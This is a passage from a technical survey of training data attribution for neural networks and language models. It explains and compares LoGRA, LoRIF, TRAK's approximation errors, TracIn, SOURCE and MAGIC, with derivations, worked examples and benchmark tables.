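Large language models make the projection much harder. LoGRA, which Choe and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the fact that the gradient of a linear layer is a matrix. If the layer has $I$ inputs and $O$ outputs, its gradient $\nabla_W L$ has $O$ rows and $I$ columns. LoGRA multiplies it by a small random matrix on each side:

$$\tilde G=P_{\text{out}}^\top\,(\nabla_W L)\,P_{\text{in}}.$$

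The result has $d_2$ rows and $d_1$ columns, so it contains $D=d_1d_2$ numbers.

If a layer has 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, reducing each side by a factor of 8 gives a projected gradient with $96\times384=36{,}864$ entries. An ordinary projection to that size would need a random matrix with 87 billion entries, while $P_{\text{in}}$ and $P_{\text{out}}$ have about 1.25 million in total. LoGRA can also avoid forming the full gradient by projecting the layer's inputs and output gradients at each token (a word or part of a word) and then multiplying the two.

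LoGRA stores the projected gradients of all the training examples, so it can answer later queries without computing them again. For each layer it scores an example by

$$g_{\text{test}}^\top\,(G^\top G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,g_i,$$

where the rows of $G$ are the stored gradients. These are gradients of the loss, so a positive score predicts that removing the example will raise the test loss. The layers' scores are added up. There is usually only one trained model, because training many large models to average over, as TRAK does, would be too expensive.

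Storage is still a problem, because the stored gradients take up space proportional to $nD$ and the inverse matrix for each layer has $D^2$ entries. For GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and 232,585 training sequences, the gradients take up 575 GiB when each side shrinks by a factor of 8. In one timing test, loading them took 96% of the time to answer a batch of queries. Shrinking each side by a factor of 4 gives more accurate estimates, but the matrix to invert for the layer above would take up more than 80 GB.

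LoRIF reduces both. It stores each projected gradient as a product of two thin matrices with $c$ columns each, $\tilde G\approx uv^\top$. This takes $c(d_1+d_2)$ numbers instead of $d_1d_2$, or 480 instead of 36,864 for the example layer with $c=1$. The approximation is rough. In GPT-2 small, $c=1$ keeps only about 30% to 38% of the gradient's squared length.

For the inverse, LoRIF finds the $r$ directions in which the stored gradients are largest and treats the curvature in all other directions as zero. If the columns of $V$ are these directions and $s_j$ are the corresponding singular values of $G$, which measure the gradients' size along each direction, then

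$$(G^\top G+\lambda I)^{-1}\approx\frac1\lambda\left[I-V\,\mathrm{diag}\Big(\frac{s_j^2}{s_j^2+\lambda}\Big)V^\top\right].$$

This needs $Dr$ numbers instead of $D^2$. With $r=0$, the score is just an inner product of gradients divided by $\lambda$.

The authors' tests on GPT-2 small show what the compression gains and costs. They computed the LDS from 100 random halves of the data, with five models trained on each:

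| Method | Reduction per side | $c$ | Stored data | Time for 487 queries | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoGRA | 8 | – | 575 GiB | 211 s | 0.312 |
| LoRIF | 4 | 32 | 511 GiB | 287 s | 0.343 |
| LoGRA | 16 | – | 144 GiB | 56 s | 0.214 |
| LoRIF | 4 | 1 | 17 GiB | 26 s | 0.207 |
| EK-FAC | none | – | 2 GiB | 20 hours | 0.394 |

LoRIF matches LoGRA with far less storage when the budget is small, but its best result requires nearly as much storage as LoGRA's and takes longer. Storing the projected gradients uncompressed, with a reduction of 4, raised the LDS to 0.388 but took 2,298 GiB. EK-FAC scored highest because it doesn't project the gradients. It stores only the curvature and recomputes the training gradients for each batch of queries, so it takes 20 hours.

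*LoRIF* also applies both methods to the fine-tuning data of much larger models. For OLMo-3-7B, with 7 billion parameters and 2.2 million training examples, LoGRA stored 1,639 GiB, while LoRIF stored 81 GiB and had slightly lower quality. For Apertus-70B, with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million examples, computing the gradients and preparing the index took 180 to 200 hours with either method.

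Retraining these models on many subsets would take too much computation, so the quality scores come from a substitute called the tail-patch score. It measures how much the probability of the queried text rises when the finished model is trained for one more step on the examples that a method ranks highest. On GPT-2 small, the tail-patch score rose with the LDS across the gradient-based methods. However, it tests only the highest-ranked examples, and it measures the effect of training on them once more, which can differ from the effect of never having trained on them.

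## Which of TRAK's approximations cause its errors

TRAK makes three approximations. It replaces the network with a linear model whose features are gradients, takes a Newton step instead of refitting that model, and projects the gradients to $k$ dimensions. Park and colleagues' LDS tests measured the combined result. In *Imperfect Influence, Preserved Rankings*, Tong, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) analysed the error from each approximation and found that the Newton step adds little, while linearisation and projection can each cause an error as large as the effect being estimated.

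Their main theorems describe a single model, without averaging over networks or soft thresholding. The theorems also include the leverage correction and the curvature weights, both of which Park and colleagues dropped.

### The assumptions

The theorems concern a model with $d$ parameters and $n$ training examples, where $d<n$. The labels come from a model of the same form with true parameters $\beta^*$, and training minimises the loss without a penalty. Tong and colleagues also assume that:

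- the Hessian of the average training loss is well conditioned near the fit, with every eigenvalue within a constant factor of $1/\|\beta^*\|^2$;
- the loss is strongly convex in the model's output, so its second derivative stays above a fixed positive number;
- the gradient of the output has a length of about 1, up to logarithmic factors, and the second derivatives of the output are at most of order $1/\|\beta^*\|^2$;
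- $\|\beta^*\|^2$ grows more slowly than $n$.

Logistic regression satisfies these assumptions if its logits stay moderate. For a network with one hidden layer, $n$ must exceed $d$ and be much larger than the square of the width. Part of the paper's check for this network uses a linear activation function in place of the original. A well-trained classifier can easily violate strong convexity, because the curvature of the logistic loss is only 0.0001 when the network gives the correct label a probability of 99.99%.

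### Self-effects and effects on new data

Tong and colleagues compare two extremes. In one, the test point is the training example itself, so the leave-one-out effect is the example's effect on its own prediction, called its self-effect. In the other, the test point is independent of the whole training set.

A rough calculation shows how large these effects are. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the output on example $i$, $g(z)$ the gradient at the test point and $\ell'_i$ the derivative of the loss on example $i$ with respect to the output. Under the assumptions, the Hessian of the summed loss is roughly $n/\|\beta^*\|^2$ times the identity matrix, so

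$$\Delta_i(z)\approx\frac{\|\beta^*\|^2}{n}\;\ell'_i\;g(z)^\top g_i.$$

A training example's effect on itself is about $\|\beta^*\|$ times its typical effect on an independent test point. For the self-effect, the inner product is $\|g_i\|^2$, which is about 1, so the effect is about $\|\beta^*\|^2/n$. The gradient at an independent test point typically has a component of only $1/\|\beta^*\|$ along $g_i$, so the effect there is about $\|\beta^*\|/n$. In a logistic regression with 100 coefficients of size 1, self-effects are therefore about 10 times as large.

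Because of this gap, an estimate can be badly wrong about the size of an effect and still tell the two cases apart.

### Linearisation

Tong and colleagues prove that the linearisation error is at most of the same order as the effect in both cases. The error can be smaller than this bound, and it is zero for a model that is already linear in its parameters. In simulations with three classes, however, the error grew with the number of features and shrank with $n$ at the same rates as the effect.

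The Hessian explains why. For a loss that depends on the parameters through the output $f$, it is

$$\sum_j\Big(\ell''_j\,g_jg_j^\top+\ell'_j\,\nabla^2f(x_j)\Big),$$

and linearisation drops the second term. TRAK's output, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ for the correct class, is nonlinear in the parameters when there are more than two classes, even if the classifier itself is linear. Let $p_y$ be the probability of class $y$ and $v_y$ the gradient of $\log p_y$. Averaged over the possible labels, one input contributes

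$$\sum_y p_y\,v_yv_y^\top\quad\text{(exact)},\qquad \sum_y p_y\,\frac{p_y}{1-p_y}\,v_yv_y^\top\quad\text{(linearised)}.$$

If all $K$ classes are equally likely, the linearised curvature is too small by a factor of $K-1$. With three classes, it is half the true curvature, so the estimated effects are about twice as large as they should be. This hardly changes their ranking, because every estimate is off by the same factor. If the classes are not equally likely, the factor differs between directions and the ranking can change too.

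### The Newton step

A Newton step gives almost the same result as refitting the linearised model. The theorems bound the relative difference by about $1/\sqrt n$. In simulations it was smaller, around $1/n$ for self-effects and $\sqrt d/n$ for new test points. Rubinstein and Hopkins' results for logistic regression imply the same $\sqrt d/n$ rate.

Leverage is also small under these assumptions, at about $\|\beta^*\|^2/n$. Dropping the leverage correction, as Park and colleagues did, would therefore cost little here.

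### Projection

Pan, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Daunce*, observe that attribution methods based on random projection often lose accuracy. The analysis by Tong and colleagues shows how this can happen. Let $S$ be TRAK's Gaussian projection matrix, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. Projection replaces the inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$ with $S(S^\top HS)^{-1}S^\top$. If $H$ is a multiple of the identity, the only change to the estimate is that $g(z)^\top g_i$ becomes

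$$g(z)^\top\,\Pi\,g_i,\qquad \Pi=S(S^\top S)^{-1}S^\top.$$

The matrix $\Pi$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in a random $k$-dimensional subspace. On average, it keeps a fraction $k/d$ of the vector's squared length.

For a self-effect, the new inner product is $\|\Pi g_i\|^2$, so the estimate shrinks by a factor of $k/d$. For an independent test point, the inner product is typically about $\|\Pi g_i\|/\|\beta^*\|$. The length $\|\Pi g_i\|$ is about $\sqrt{k/d}$, so this estimate shrinks only by $\sqrt{k/d}$. The theorem gives the same rates, up to small factors, for any well-conditioned Hessian:

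$$\text{self-effect: }\ \frac{\|\beta^*\|^2}{n}\cdot\frac kd,\qquad\text{new test point: }\ \frac{\|\beta^*\|}{n}\cdot\sqrt{\frac kd}.$$

Dividing one by the other gives a ratio of $\|\beta^*\|\sqrt{k/d}$. Self-effects stand out only if this ratio is much larger than 1, which requires

$$k\gg\frac{d}{\|\beta^*\|^2}.$$

Under the theorem's assumptions, this condition is weak. The $d$ eigenvalues of the average of $g_ig_i^\top$ are each about $1/\|\beta^*\|^2$, and their sum is the average squared length of a gradient, which is about 1. So $d$ can't be much larger than $\|\beta^*\|^2$, and the condition only requires $k$ to be much larger than 1, up to logarithmic factors, so a user can't work out from it how many dimensions are enough.

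Ranking training examples for a new test point is harder than separating the two cases. If the gradients spread evenly over all $d$ directions, the covariance between projected and unprojected estimates is $k/d$ times the variance of the unprojected ones. The standard deviation of the projected estimates is $\sqrt{k/d}$ times that of the unprojected ones, so the correlation between them is $\sqrt{k/d}$, or 0.5 at $k=0.25d$.

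Averaging helps because different random projections produce different errors. Averaging over ten independent projections of the same gradients raises the correlation at $k=0.25d$ to about 0.88. Tong and colleagues find that averaging the estimates from $M$ independent models and projections relaxes the condition to $Mk\gg d/\|\beta^*\|^2$. TRAK instead averages the two factors of its formula separately, which generally leaves an error in the size of the estimates no matter how many networks it uses.

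### A simulation with three classes

Tong and colleagues simulated a three-class linear classifier with 100 Gaussian features and 200 parameters, with $\|\beta^*\|^2=100$. They removed 100 training examples, one at a time, and measured the effects on the removed examples and on ten new test points.

The table shows the size of the effects, ignoring sign. In each row, 95% of the self-effects are larger than the value in the second column, and 95% of the effects on new points are smaller than the value in the third. A ratio below 1 means the two groups overlap considerably.

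| Quantity | Self-effects, 5% quantile | New points, 95% quantile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0.111 | 0.067 | 1.66 |
| After linearisation | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| After the Newton step | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| Projected, $k=0.75d$ | 0.135 | 0.096 | 1.42 |
| Projected, $k=0.5d$ | 0.081 | 0.073 | 1.11 |
| Projected, $k=0.25d$ | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.89 |
| Projected, $k=0.1d$ | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.42 |

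Linearisation raised the two quantiles by about 60% and 80%, somewhat less than the doubling expected for three equally likely classes. Projection then shrank them. The two errors are in opposite directions, so a projected estimate can be about the right size by coincidence.

The theory predicts that the ratio falls as $\sqrt{k/d}$. Starting from 1.49, that gives 1.05 at $k=0.5d$, 0.75 at $0.25d$ and 0.47 at $0.1d$, close to the measured values. The predicted ratio reaches 1 at about $k=0.45d$, or 90 dimensions. That is about 45 times $d/\|\beta^*\|^2$, which is only 2 here. Keeping the quantiles apart takes such a large $k$ because effects vary widely within each group. The true self-effects run from 0.111 at the 5% quantile to 0.607 at the 95% quantile, so the tails of the two groups are close together even though their typical values differ tenfold.

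### Rankings on CIFAR-10

Tong and colleagues also tested the three steps on real images. They reduced each CIFAR-10 image to 200 features by random projection and fitted a ten-class logistic regression with 1,800 parameters, which reached a test accuracy of 38.7%. For 100 test images, they ranked 100 training images from the largest positive effect down, by the true effect of removal and by each estimate. The table shows the average share of the true top 1, 10 or 50 images that each method also placed in its top group of the same size.

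| Method | Top 1 | Top 10 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After linearisation | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| After the Newton step | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Projected, $k=0.75d$ | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Projected, $k=0.5d$ | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Projected, $k=0.25d$ | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Random order | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The Newton step again made almost no difference. Linearisation alone lost about a quarter of the top ten, and projection to a quarter of the dimensions lost about two thirds. The top-50 scores are less impressive than they look, because picking half of the images at random would score 0.5.

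After the Newton step, the top five training examples were in the right order for only 6 of the 100 test images, and the top ten for none.

### How far the separation extends

Tong and colleagues conclude that TRAK can separate large effects from small ones but doesn't preserve the exact ranking. The CIFAR-10 results support the claim about rankings. The claim about separation is limited because the large effects in the theorems are effects of an example on itself. The theorems show that if a test image is a copy of a training image, that training image's estimate will stand out when $k$ is large enough. An ordinary test image is new to the model, so every training example falls into the small-effect case, and the theorems don't show that TRAK can identify the most influential ones.

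Many practical cases lie between these extremes, such as a test image that resembles a few training images. Tong and colleagues model this with Gaussian inputs:

$$x_{\text{new}}=\alpha\,x_i+\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\;x',$$

where $x'$ is independent of the training set. They argue that the effect of example $i$ is then about $\alpha$ times its self-effect, as long as this is larger than the effect on an independent point. The approximation errors shrink by the same factor. For the estimate to stand out after projection, $\alpha\|\beta^*\|\sqrt{k/d}$ must be much larger than 1. The required $k$ therefore grows as $1/\alpha^2$, and a correlation of 0.1 needs 100 times as many dimensions as an exact copy.

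The argument is only a proof sketch. It splits the gradient, as a function of the input, into polynomial parts, and a part of degree $m$ is multiplied by $\alpha^m$. The effect is proportional to $\alpha$ only if the gradient has a substantial linear part. In a simulation with $\alpha$ between −1 and 1, the effects roughly followed this pattern, but the estimates scattered more widely as $k$ decreased.

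### More parameters than examples

The models TRAK is usually applied to, such as ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, have far more parameters than training examples, so the gradients can't span parameter space and the assumption of a well-conditioned Hessian fails. With $k=20{,}000$ and ResNet-9's $d = 2$ million parameters, a factor of $k/d$ would shrink self-effects to 1% of their size.

Tong and colleagues suggest adding a ridge penalty, which makes the Hessian invertible, and expect the same scaling if the other conditions still hold. They leave a full analysis to future work. The conditions matter because the proof's bounds loosen by a factor of the Hessian's condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue. With $k/d=0.01$, a condition number of 100 is enough that the bounds no longer guarantee any shrinkage.

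Researchers usually justify projection with the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, as *Under the Influence* (2026) does for gradients with about 100 million entries. The lemma guarantees that on the order of $\log n$ dimensions are enough to roughly preserve the distances between $n$ vectors. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* that this guarantee doesn't cover what happens when we invert the projected curvature matrix.

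They show that, without a penalty, projection preserves every estimate exactly if it keeps all the directions in which the curvature is nonzero. This requires $k$ to be at least the rank of the curvature matrix, which is typically about $n$ when parameters outnumber examples. With a smaller $k$, no fixed bound on the relative error holds for every pair of gradients. The calculation of $k/d$ above also applies with the rank in place of $d$, because a Gaussian projection restricted to a subspace is still Gaussian. For CIFAR-10, this fraction is about $20{,}000/50{,}000=0.4$, so the effect is much milder than with 0.01. But the average leverage in TRAK's projected regression is also $k/n=0.4$, so the correction that TRAK drops is no longer negligible.

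A ridge penalty $\lambda$ reduces the number of dimensions needed. If the curvature matrix has eigenvalues $\mu_j$, Hu and colleagues show that $k$ need only be on the order of $d_\lambda/\varepsilon^2$ for an error level $\varepsilon$, where

$$d_\lambda=\sum_j\frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j+\lambda}$$

is the effective dimension. It equals the sum of the leverages in a kernel ridge regression with the gradients as features. Suppose 1,000 eigenvalues equal $9\lambda$ and another 49,000 equal $\lambda/99$. The rank is 50,000, but the effective dimension is only 1,390.

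This seems to conflict with the expectation that the factor of $k/d$ remains under a ridge penalty, but the two papers apply the penalty differently. Tong and colleagues project the penalty along with the Hessian, which makes it about $d/k$ times stronger relative to the projected curvature. Hu and colleagues add the penalty at its original strength after projection, as LoGRA does.

Even then, the guarantee is better for large effects than for small ones. The error bound is $\varepsilon$ times the geometric mean of two terms, each of which compares one gradient with itself, as a self-effect does. If both terms are 1 and the estimate for the pair should be 0.01, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 allows an error of 0.1, ten times the correct value. A new test point adds further error if part of its gradient lies outside the span of the training gradients. That part has no effect on the unprojected estimate,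 but projection mixes it with the rest, and the resulting error falls only as $1/\sqrt k$.

The theorems by Tong and colleagues can't explain why TRAK's LDS falls at large $k$ on the cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, because they assume that $n$ is much larger than $d$, and therefore than $k$. When $k$ approaches $n$ and there is no penalty, the projected regression has nearly as many features as examples, and its inverse can become unstable.

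## Estimates that follow the whole training run

TRAK computes its kernel from the final weights, so even without projection it describes only the end of training. A training image can shape a network's features in the first few epochs but have almost no gradient by the last, when the network is nearly certain of its label. A formula that uses only the final weights also doesn't account for the order of the data, although later updates can erase much of what an early batch contributed. TracIn, SOURCE and MAGIC use information from the whole run, which avoids these problems to different degrees.

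### Effects that change sign during training

In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) measured how one example's effect on another changes during training. They trained a two-layer linear network to list the properties of animals and plants. A network like this first learns to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats.

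Lee and colleagues removed the dog from the training set, retrained, and compared the losses on the other examples throughout training. Early on, removing the dog raised the loss on the sparrow, because the network was still learning what animals have in common. Once the network began to separate mammals from birds, removing the dog lowered the loss on the sparrow. Retraining, a formula derived for this network and the Bayesian influence function all gave similar curves, with peaks where the network began to learn a new distinction. In another experiment, they left out an example for only a short part of training. The loss changed most when that period coincided with the estimated peak.

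Lee and colleagues also applied the Bayesian influence function to saved checkpoints of Pythia language models. Very early in training, opening and closing delimiters such as brackets helped the model predict each other, but they soon had the opposite effect. Tokens that continue a pattern from earlier in the text began to influence each other more strongly after about 128 steps, and their influence peaked at around 30,000 steps. These are estimates, which they did not check by retraining the models without the tokens.

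### Two steps of gradient descent

A model with one parameter shows how later updates change the effect of an earlier example. The prediction is $\theta x$, the loss is $\frac12(y-\theta x)^2$, the learning rate is 0.2 and $\theta$ starts at 0. Example A has $x=1$ and $y=1$, and example B has $x=2$ and $y=1$. The test input is 1, so the output is $\theta$.

If we train on A first, the error is 1, so $\theta$ rises by $0.2\times1\times1$ to 0.2. The model then predicts 0.4 on B, where the error is 0.6, so $\theta$ rises by $0.2\times2\times0.6=0.24$ to 0.44. If we skip the step on A, the error on B is 1 and $\theta$ rises from 0 to 0.4. Removing A therefore lowers the output by only 0.04, although the step on A raised it by 0.2.

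The step on B shrinks the effect because it corrects part of whatever difference it finds. The loss on B has a curvature of $x^2=4$, so the step multiplies any earlier difference in $\theta$ by $1-0.2\times4=0.2$. If we train on B first, no later step shrinks A's effect:

| | A, then B | B, then A |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Effect of removing A | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| Influence function at the final weights | −0.112 | −0.096 |

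The influence function estimates a slightly larger influence for A in the run where A's actual effect was a third as large. It assumes that training has reached the minimum (0.6 here), where the order of the steps no longer matters.

The same reasoning works for a network trained in batches of $b$ examples. Let $H_k$ be the Hessian of the loss on batch $k$, and let $T$ be the number of steps. To first order, removing example $i$ changes the final weights by

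$$\sum_{k:\,i\in\text{batch }k}\frac{\eta_k}{b}\,(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{k+1}H_{k+1})\,\nabla L(z_i,\theta_k).$$

Each term starts with the update that the example caused and passes it through every later step, a calculation called unrolling. Multiplying the result by the gradient of the test output gives the influence estimate.

### TracIn

TracIn was the simplest of the three methods to derive. Whenever training uses an example, the loss on a test example changes a little, and TracIn adds up these changes. If each step uses one example, the exact changes for all the training examples add up to the total fall in the test loss from the start of training to the end. In practice, TracIn approximates each change by an inner product of gradients:

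$$\hat\Delta_i(z)=\sum_{t}\eta_t\,\nabla f(z,\theta_t)^\top\nabla L(z_i,\theta_t).$$

With a single output, $\nabla L(z_i,\theta_t)$ is the derivative of the loss times the gradient of the output on example $i$. Each term is therefore a coefficient times the empirical NTK at time $t$, and both change during training. Saving the network's parameters at every step would take too much storage, so the usual version sums over a few checkpoints, as if the network had trained on every example at each checkpoint.

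TracIn leaves out the factors for later steps. In the two-step example, its score for A is −0.20 when A comes first, five times the true effect, and −0.12 when A comes last, which is correct. With A first, the scores of −0.20 for A and −0.24 for B account for the whole rise from 0 to 0.44, but without A, the step on B would have raised the output by 0.40. As with representer points, dividing a total among the examples doesn't give the effects of removing them.

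*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, which introduced TracIn, defends this choice. If the training set contains near-copies of an example, removing one may change nothing even though the copies matter together, so the paper considers the effect of removal the worse thing to measure. It therefore did not compare TracIn with retraining after removal. On MNIST, the gradient approximation correlated at 0.978 with the actual change in test loss at each step, which shows only that individual steps were small enough for the approximation to work.

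The researchers also tested whether TracIn could find wrong labels, ranking each image by its estimated effect on its own loss. After they changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, the first 20% of TracIn's ranking contained over 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for influence functions and representer points. The mistakes ranked highest depended on the checkpoint, with more mislabelled deer and frogs at an early one and more trucks at a later one. Checkpoints from when the loss was falling were more informative than those near the end, when the gradients had become small.

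The version that uses every step can give two identical training images different scores, because the network was trained on them at different times. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that the checkpoint version gives them the same score, which makes it closer to an average over random seeds. The checkpoint version's computation grows with the product of the numbers of training examples, parameters and checkpoints.

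### SOURCE

SOURCE, introduced in the 2024 paper *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*, approximates the later factors instead of dropping them. Bae, Lin and colleagues wanted to avoid storing the weights at every step. As far as they knew, no one had applied exact unrolling to a network with more than 300,000 parameters.

SOURCE divides the run into a few segments, typically early, middle and late. Within each one, it averages the curvature and the gradients over the saved checkpoints and treats these averages as constant. If segment $\ell$ has $K_\ell$ steps, an average learning rate of $\eta_\ell$ and an average Hessian of $H_\ell$, it multiplies any earlier difference in the weights by

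$$S_\ell=e^{-\eta_\ell K_\ell H_\ell}\approx(I-\eta_\ell H_\ell)^{K_\ell}.$$

Adding up the updates that example $i$ causes within the segment, each shrunk by the steps after it, gives

$$r_\ell=\frac1n\,(I-S_\ell)\,H_\ell^{-1}\,g_{i,\ell},$$

where $g_{i,\ell}$ is the example's average gradient in that segment. The complete estimate for a run with $M$ segments is

$$\hat\Delta_i(z)=\nabla f(z,\theta_T)^\top\sum_{\ell=1}^{M}S_M\cdots S_{\ell+1}\,r_\ell.$$

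For example, in a segment of 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.1, $S_\ell$ is about 0.00005 in a direction with a curvature of 1, so the segment erases almost all of any earlier change to the weights. In a direction with a curvature of 0.01, about 90% of the change survives. The inverse Hessian would multiply the gradient by 100 in this flatter direction, as if training had reached the minimum. The factor in $r_\ell$ is only 9.5, because 100 small steps can't move the weights that far.

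A damped inverse, $1/(0.01+\lambda)$, gives nearly the same factor, 9.1, if $\lambda=1/(\eta_\ell K_\ell)=0.1$. The damped influence function is therefore roughly SOURCE with one segment, which suggests setting the damping to $1/(\eta_\ell K_\ell)$.

Bae and colleagues approximate the curvature with EK-FAC, so SOURCE takes about as much computation as calculating an EK-FAC influence function at every checkpoint. With six checkpoints, that is about six times the computation of a single EK-FAC influence calculation. A faster version first averages the weights in each segment, so with three segments it takes three times the computation of a single calculation.

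The LDS tests of SOURCE used random halves of the training data. For each half, the outputs of 5 to 100 retrained networks were averaged, depending on the task, so the scores measure effects averaged over seeds. The table gives the results for a fully connected network trained on about a tenth of FashionMNIST. HYDRA is a version of unrolling that sets the curvature to zero.

| Method | Estimates from one model | Estimates from ten models |
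|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| HYDRA | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE, averaged weights | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Averaging over more models barely improved the estimates from HYDRA and TracIn, the two methods that ignore curvature. Their errors are evidently similar in every run, so averaging can't remove them.

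SOURCE had its largest advantage where the influence function's assumptions fail. In one test, the networks trained for only three epochs on data with 30% random labels or targets. In another, they trained on digits rotated by several angles and then on digits rotated by 30 degrees, and the task was to estimate how the first set affected the final network. SOURCE can estimate this using only the first segment's contribution. In these settings, SOURCE with one model usually did better than the other methods with ten. But on CIFAR-10 with ten models, it did not have the highest LDS.

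When Bae and colleagues removed only one example at a time, the LDS dropped sharply for every method. For linear models solved exactly, the influence function's LDS rose as they removed fewer examples. Seed noise may therefore explain the drop in neural networks.

### MAGIC

MAGIC calculates the unrolled derivative exactly for one training run. Ilyas and Engstrom start from the trained model and work backwards. For ordinary gradient descent, the procedure is:

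1. Set $v$ to the gradient of the test output with respect to the final weights.
2. Load the weights and batch from the last step. For each example in the batch, add $\frac{\eta_k}{b}\,v^\top\nabla L(z_i,\theta_k)$ to its score.
3. Replace $v$ with $(I-\eta_kH_k)\,v$, and repeat from step 2 for the previous training step until reaching the start.

Automatic differentiation computes the product $H_kv$ without building the Hessian. In the two-step example with A first, $v$ starts at 1. B's gradient was −1.2, so its score is $0.2\times1\times(-1.2)=-0.24$. Then $v$ becomes 0.2, and A's score is $0.2\times0.2\times(-1)=-0.04$. Each score matches the effect of skipping that example's step.

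The backward pass needs the weights from every step, plus the running averages that an optimiser such as Adam keeps. The REPLAY algorithm saves only a few of these states and recomputes the rest. For $T$ steps, the number of saved states grows as $\log T$ and the computation as $T\log T$. *Bergson* adds an option that reduces the growth in computation to $T$ but stores on the order of $\sqrt T$ states. For a run of 10,000 steps, ignoring constants, that is about 100 saved states instead of 13.

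In practice, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation for each test example as training the model does. For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, that is 15 minutes on one graphics processor. TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower for a single test image, but most of their computation can be reused for other test images. Running MAGIC on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about 104 days.

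Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce this by estimating the scores for many test examples from fewer backward passes. If $v$ starts as a weighted sum of several test gradients, one pass gives the same weighted sum of the test examples' scores. A second pass, forwards through training, shows how much of each test example's scores that sum accounts for. They propose two ways to choose the weights. MAGE is designed to keep the total squared error small, which gives priority to test examples with large scores, while SPELL treats all test examples equally to improve the average LDS. They report that each method beats the alternatives on the measure it was designed for, both for ResNet-9 and for a language model with 92 million parameters.

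MAGIC also requires smooth training: a small change in an example's weight must not change the derivative drastically. Many standard training procedures fail this condition. Ilyas and Engstrom added a small constant inside the square root in Adam to stop the derivatives from becoming too large. Another workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then can't attribute anything to the data from those steps.

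### MAGIC's tests with a fixed seed

Ilyas and Engstrom retrained their models with the seed fixed, leaving out a different random set of examples each time. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. It was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on about 270,000 instructions by training a small set of added weights. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size, while TRAK's and EK-FAC's needed rescaling. MAGIC's LDS fell when they removed 20% of the data.

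*Bergson* repeated their experiment with GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, using 400 retrained models and 50 test passages. MAGIC had an LDS of 0.983, SOURCE 0.387 and EK-FAC 0.257. In a larger experiment, *Bergson* fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, mostly from a dataset about hazardous topics. Retraining without the 10% of tokens that MAGIC ranked most influential raised the loss on biosecurity questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%.

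The CIFAR-10 test removed 500 images at a time, but it also provides indirect evidence about single images. Chen and colleagues show that if two methods both score a subset by summing the scores of its examples, their Pearson correlation across random subsets of a fixed size is the same as across single examples. If the true effects of removing images are also roughly additive, a correlation near 0.96 for sets implies a similar one for single images. That correlation is still weak evidence that the estimates are accurate for the many images with small effects, because images with large effects dominate a Pearson correlation.

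These scores aren't directly comparable with SOURCE's 0.46 on FashionMNIST, because the networks and removal sizes differ and SOURCE's test averaged over seeds. SOURCE is at a disadvantage in a fixed-seed test, since it estimates an average over data orders and can't predict effects specific to one run.

Estimates that agree closely with the effects for one seed may not agree closely with the average effects over seeds. If the seed accounts for nine tenths of the variance in the fixed-seed effects, even perfect estimates of those effects would have a correlation of only about 0.32 with the average effects, as in the earlier calculation for noisy retraining. Averaging perfect estimates from ten seeds would raise the correlation to 0.73.

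Ilyas and Engstrom suggest this kind of averaging for studying the training procedure instead of one model. With ten seeds, it would take as much computation as 30 to 50 training runs for every test example, in addition to training the ten models. *LoRIF* reports a test of other methods against the effects of removing single examples, averaged over 50 seeds, which the section on GPT-2 describes.

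### What an exact derivative leaves out

MAGIC computes the derivative exactly, but its estimate of the effect of fully removing a training example is a linear approximation. In the two-step example, this approximation has no error because training uses each example only once and the loss is quadratic.

Now train the same model only on example A, for $T$ steps. If A has weight $w$, each step multiplies the remaining error by $1-0.2w$, so the final output is $1-(1-0.2w)^T$. Removing A returns the output to 0. The first-order estimate is minus the derivative at $w=1$, or $-0.2\,T\times0.8^{T-1}$:

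| Steps | Effect of removing A | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.200 | −0.200 |
| 2 | −0.360 | −0.320 |
| 5 | −0.672 | −0.410 |
| 20 | −0.988 | −0.058 |

After 20 steps, the model fits A almost perfectly. Reducing A's weight to 99% would barely change the result, so the derivative with respect to A's weight is close to zero even though A determined the whole prediction. This is the leverage error again, because for kernel ridge regression trained to its minimum, MAGIC would give the ordinary influence function.

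MAGIC's predictions were about the right size when Ilyas and Engstrom removed 1% of the data, so this error must have been small for most of the sets they tested. But a random set contains mostly ordinary examples and few of the unusual, memorised ones with high leverage.

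## GPT-2 and the noise in retraining results

Removing one example from a language model's training data usually changes the model so little that most tests remove many examples at once. An appendix to *LoRIF* describes an experiment that removed one example at a time. The researchers took 1,024 sequences from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and picked 50 of them at random. With each of 50 seeds, they trained GPT-2 small once on all 1,024 sequences and 50 more times, each time leaving out a different one of the 50 picked sequences, for 2,550 training runs in total.

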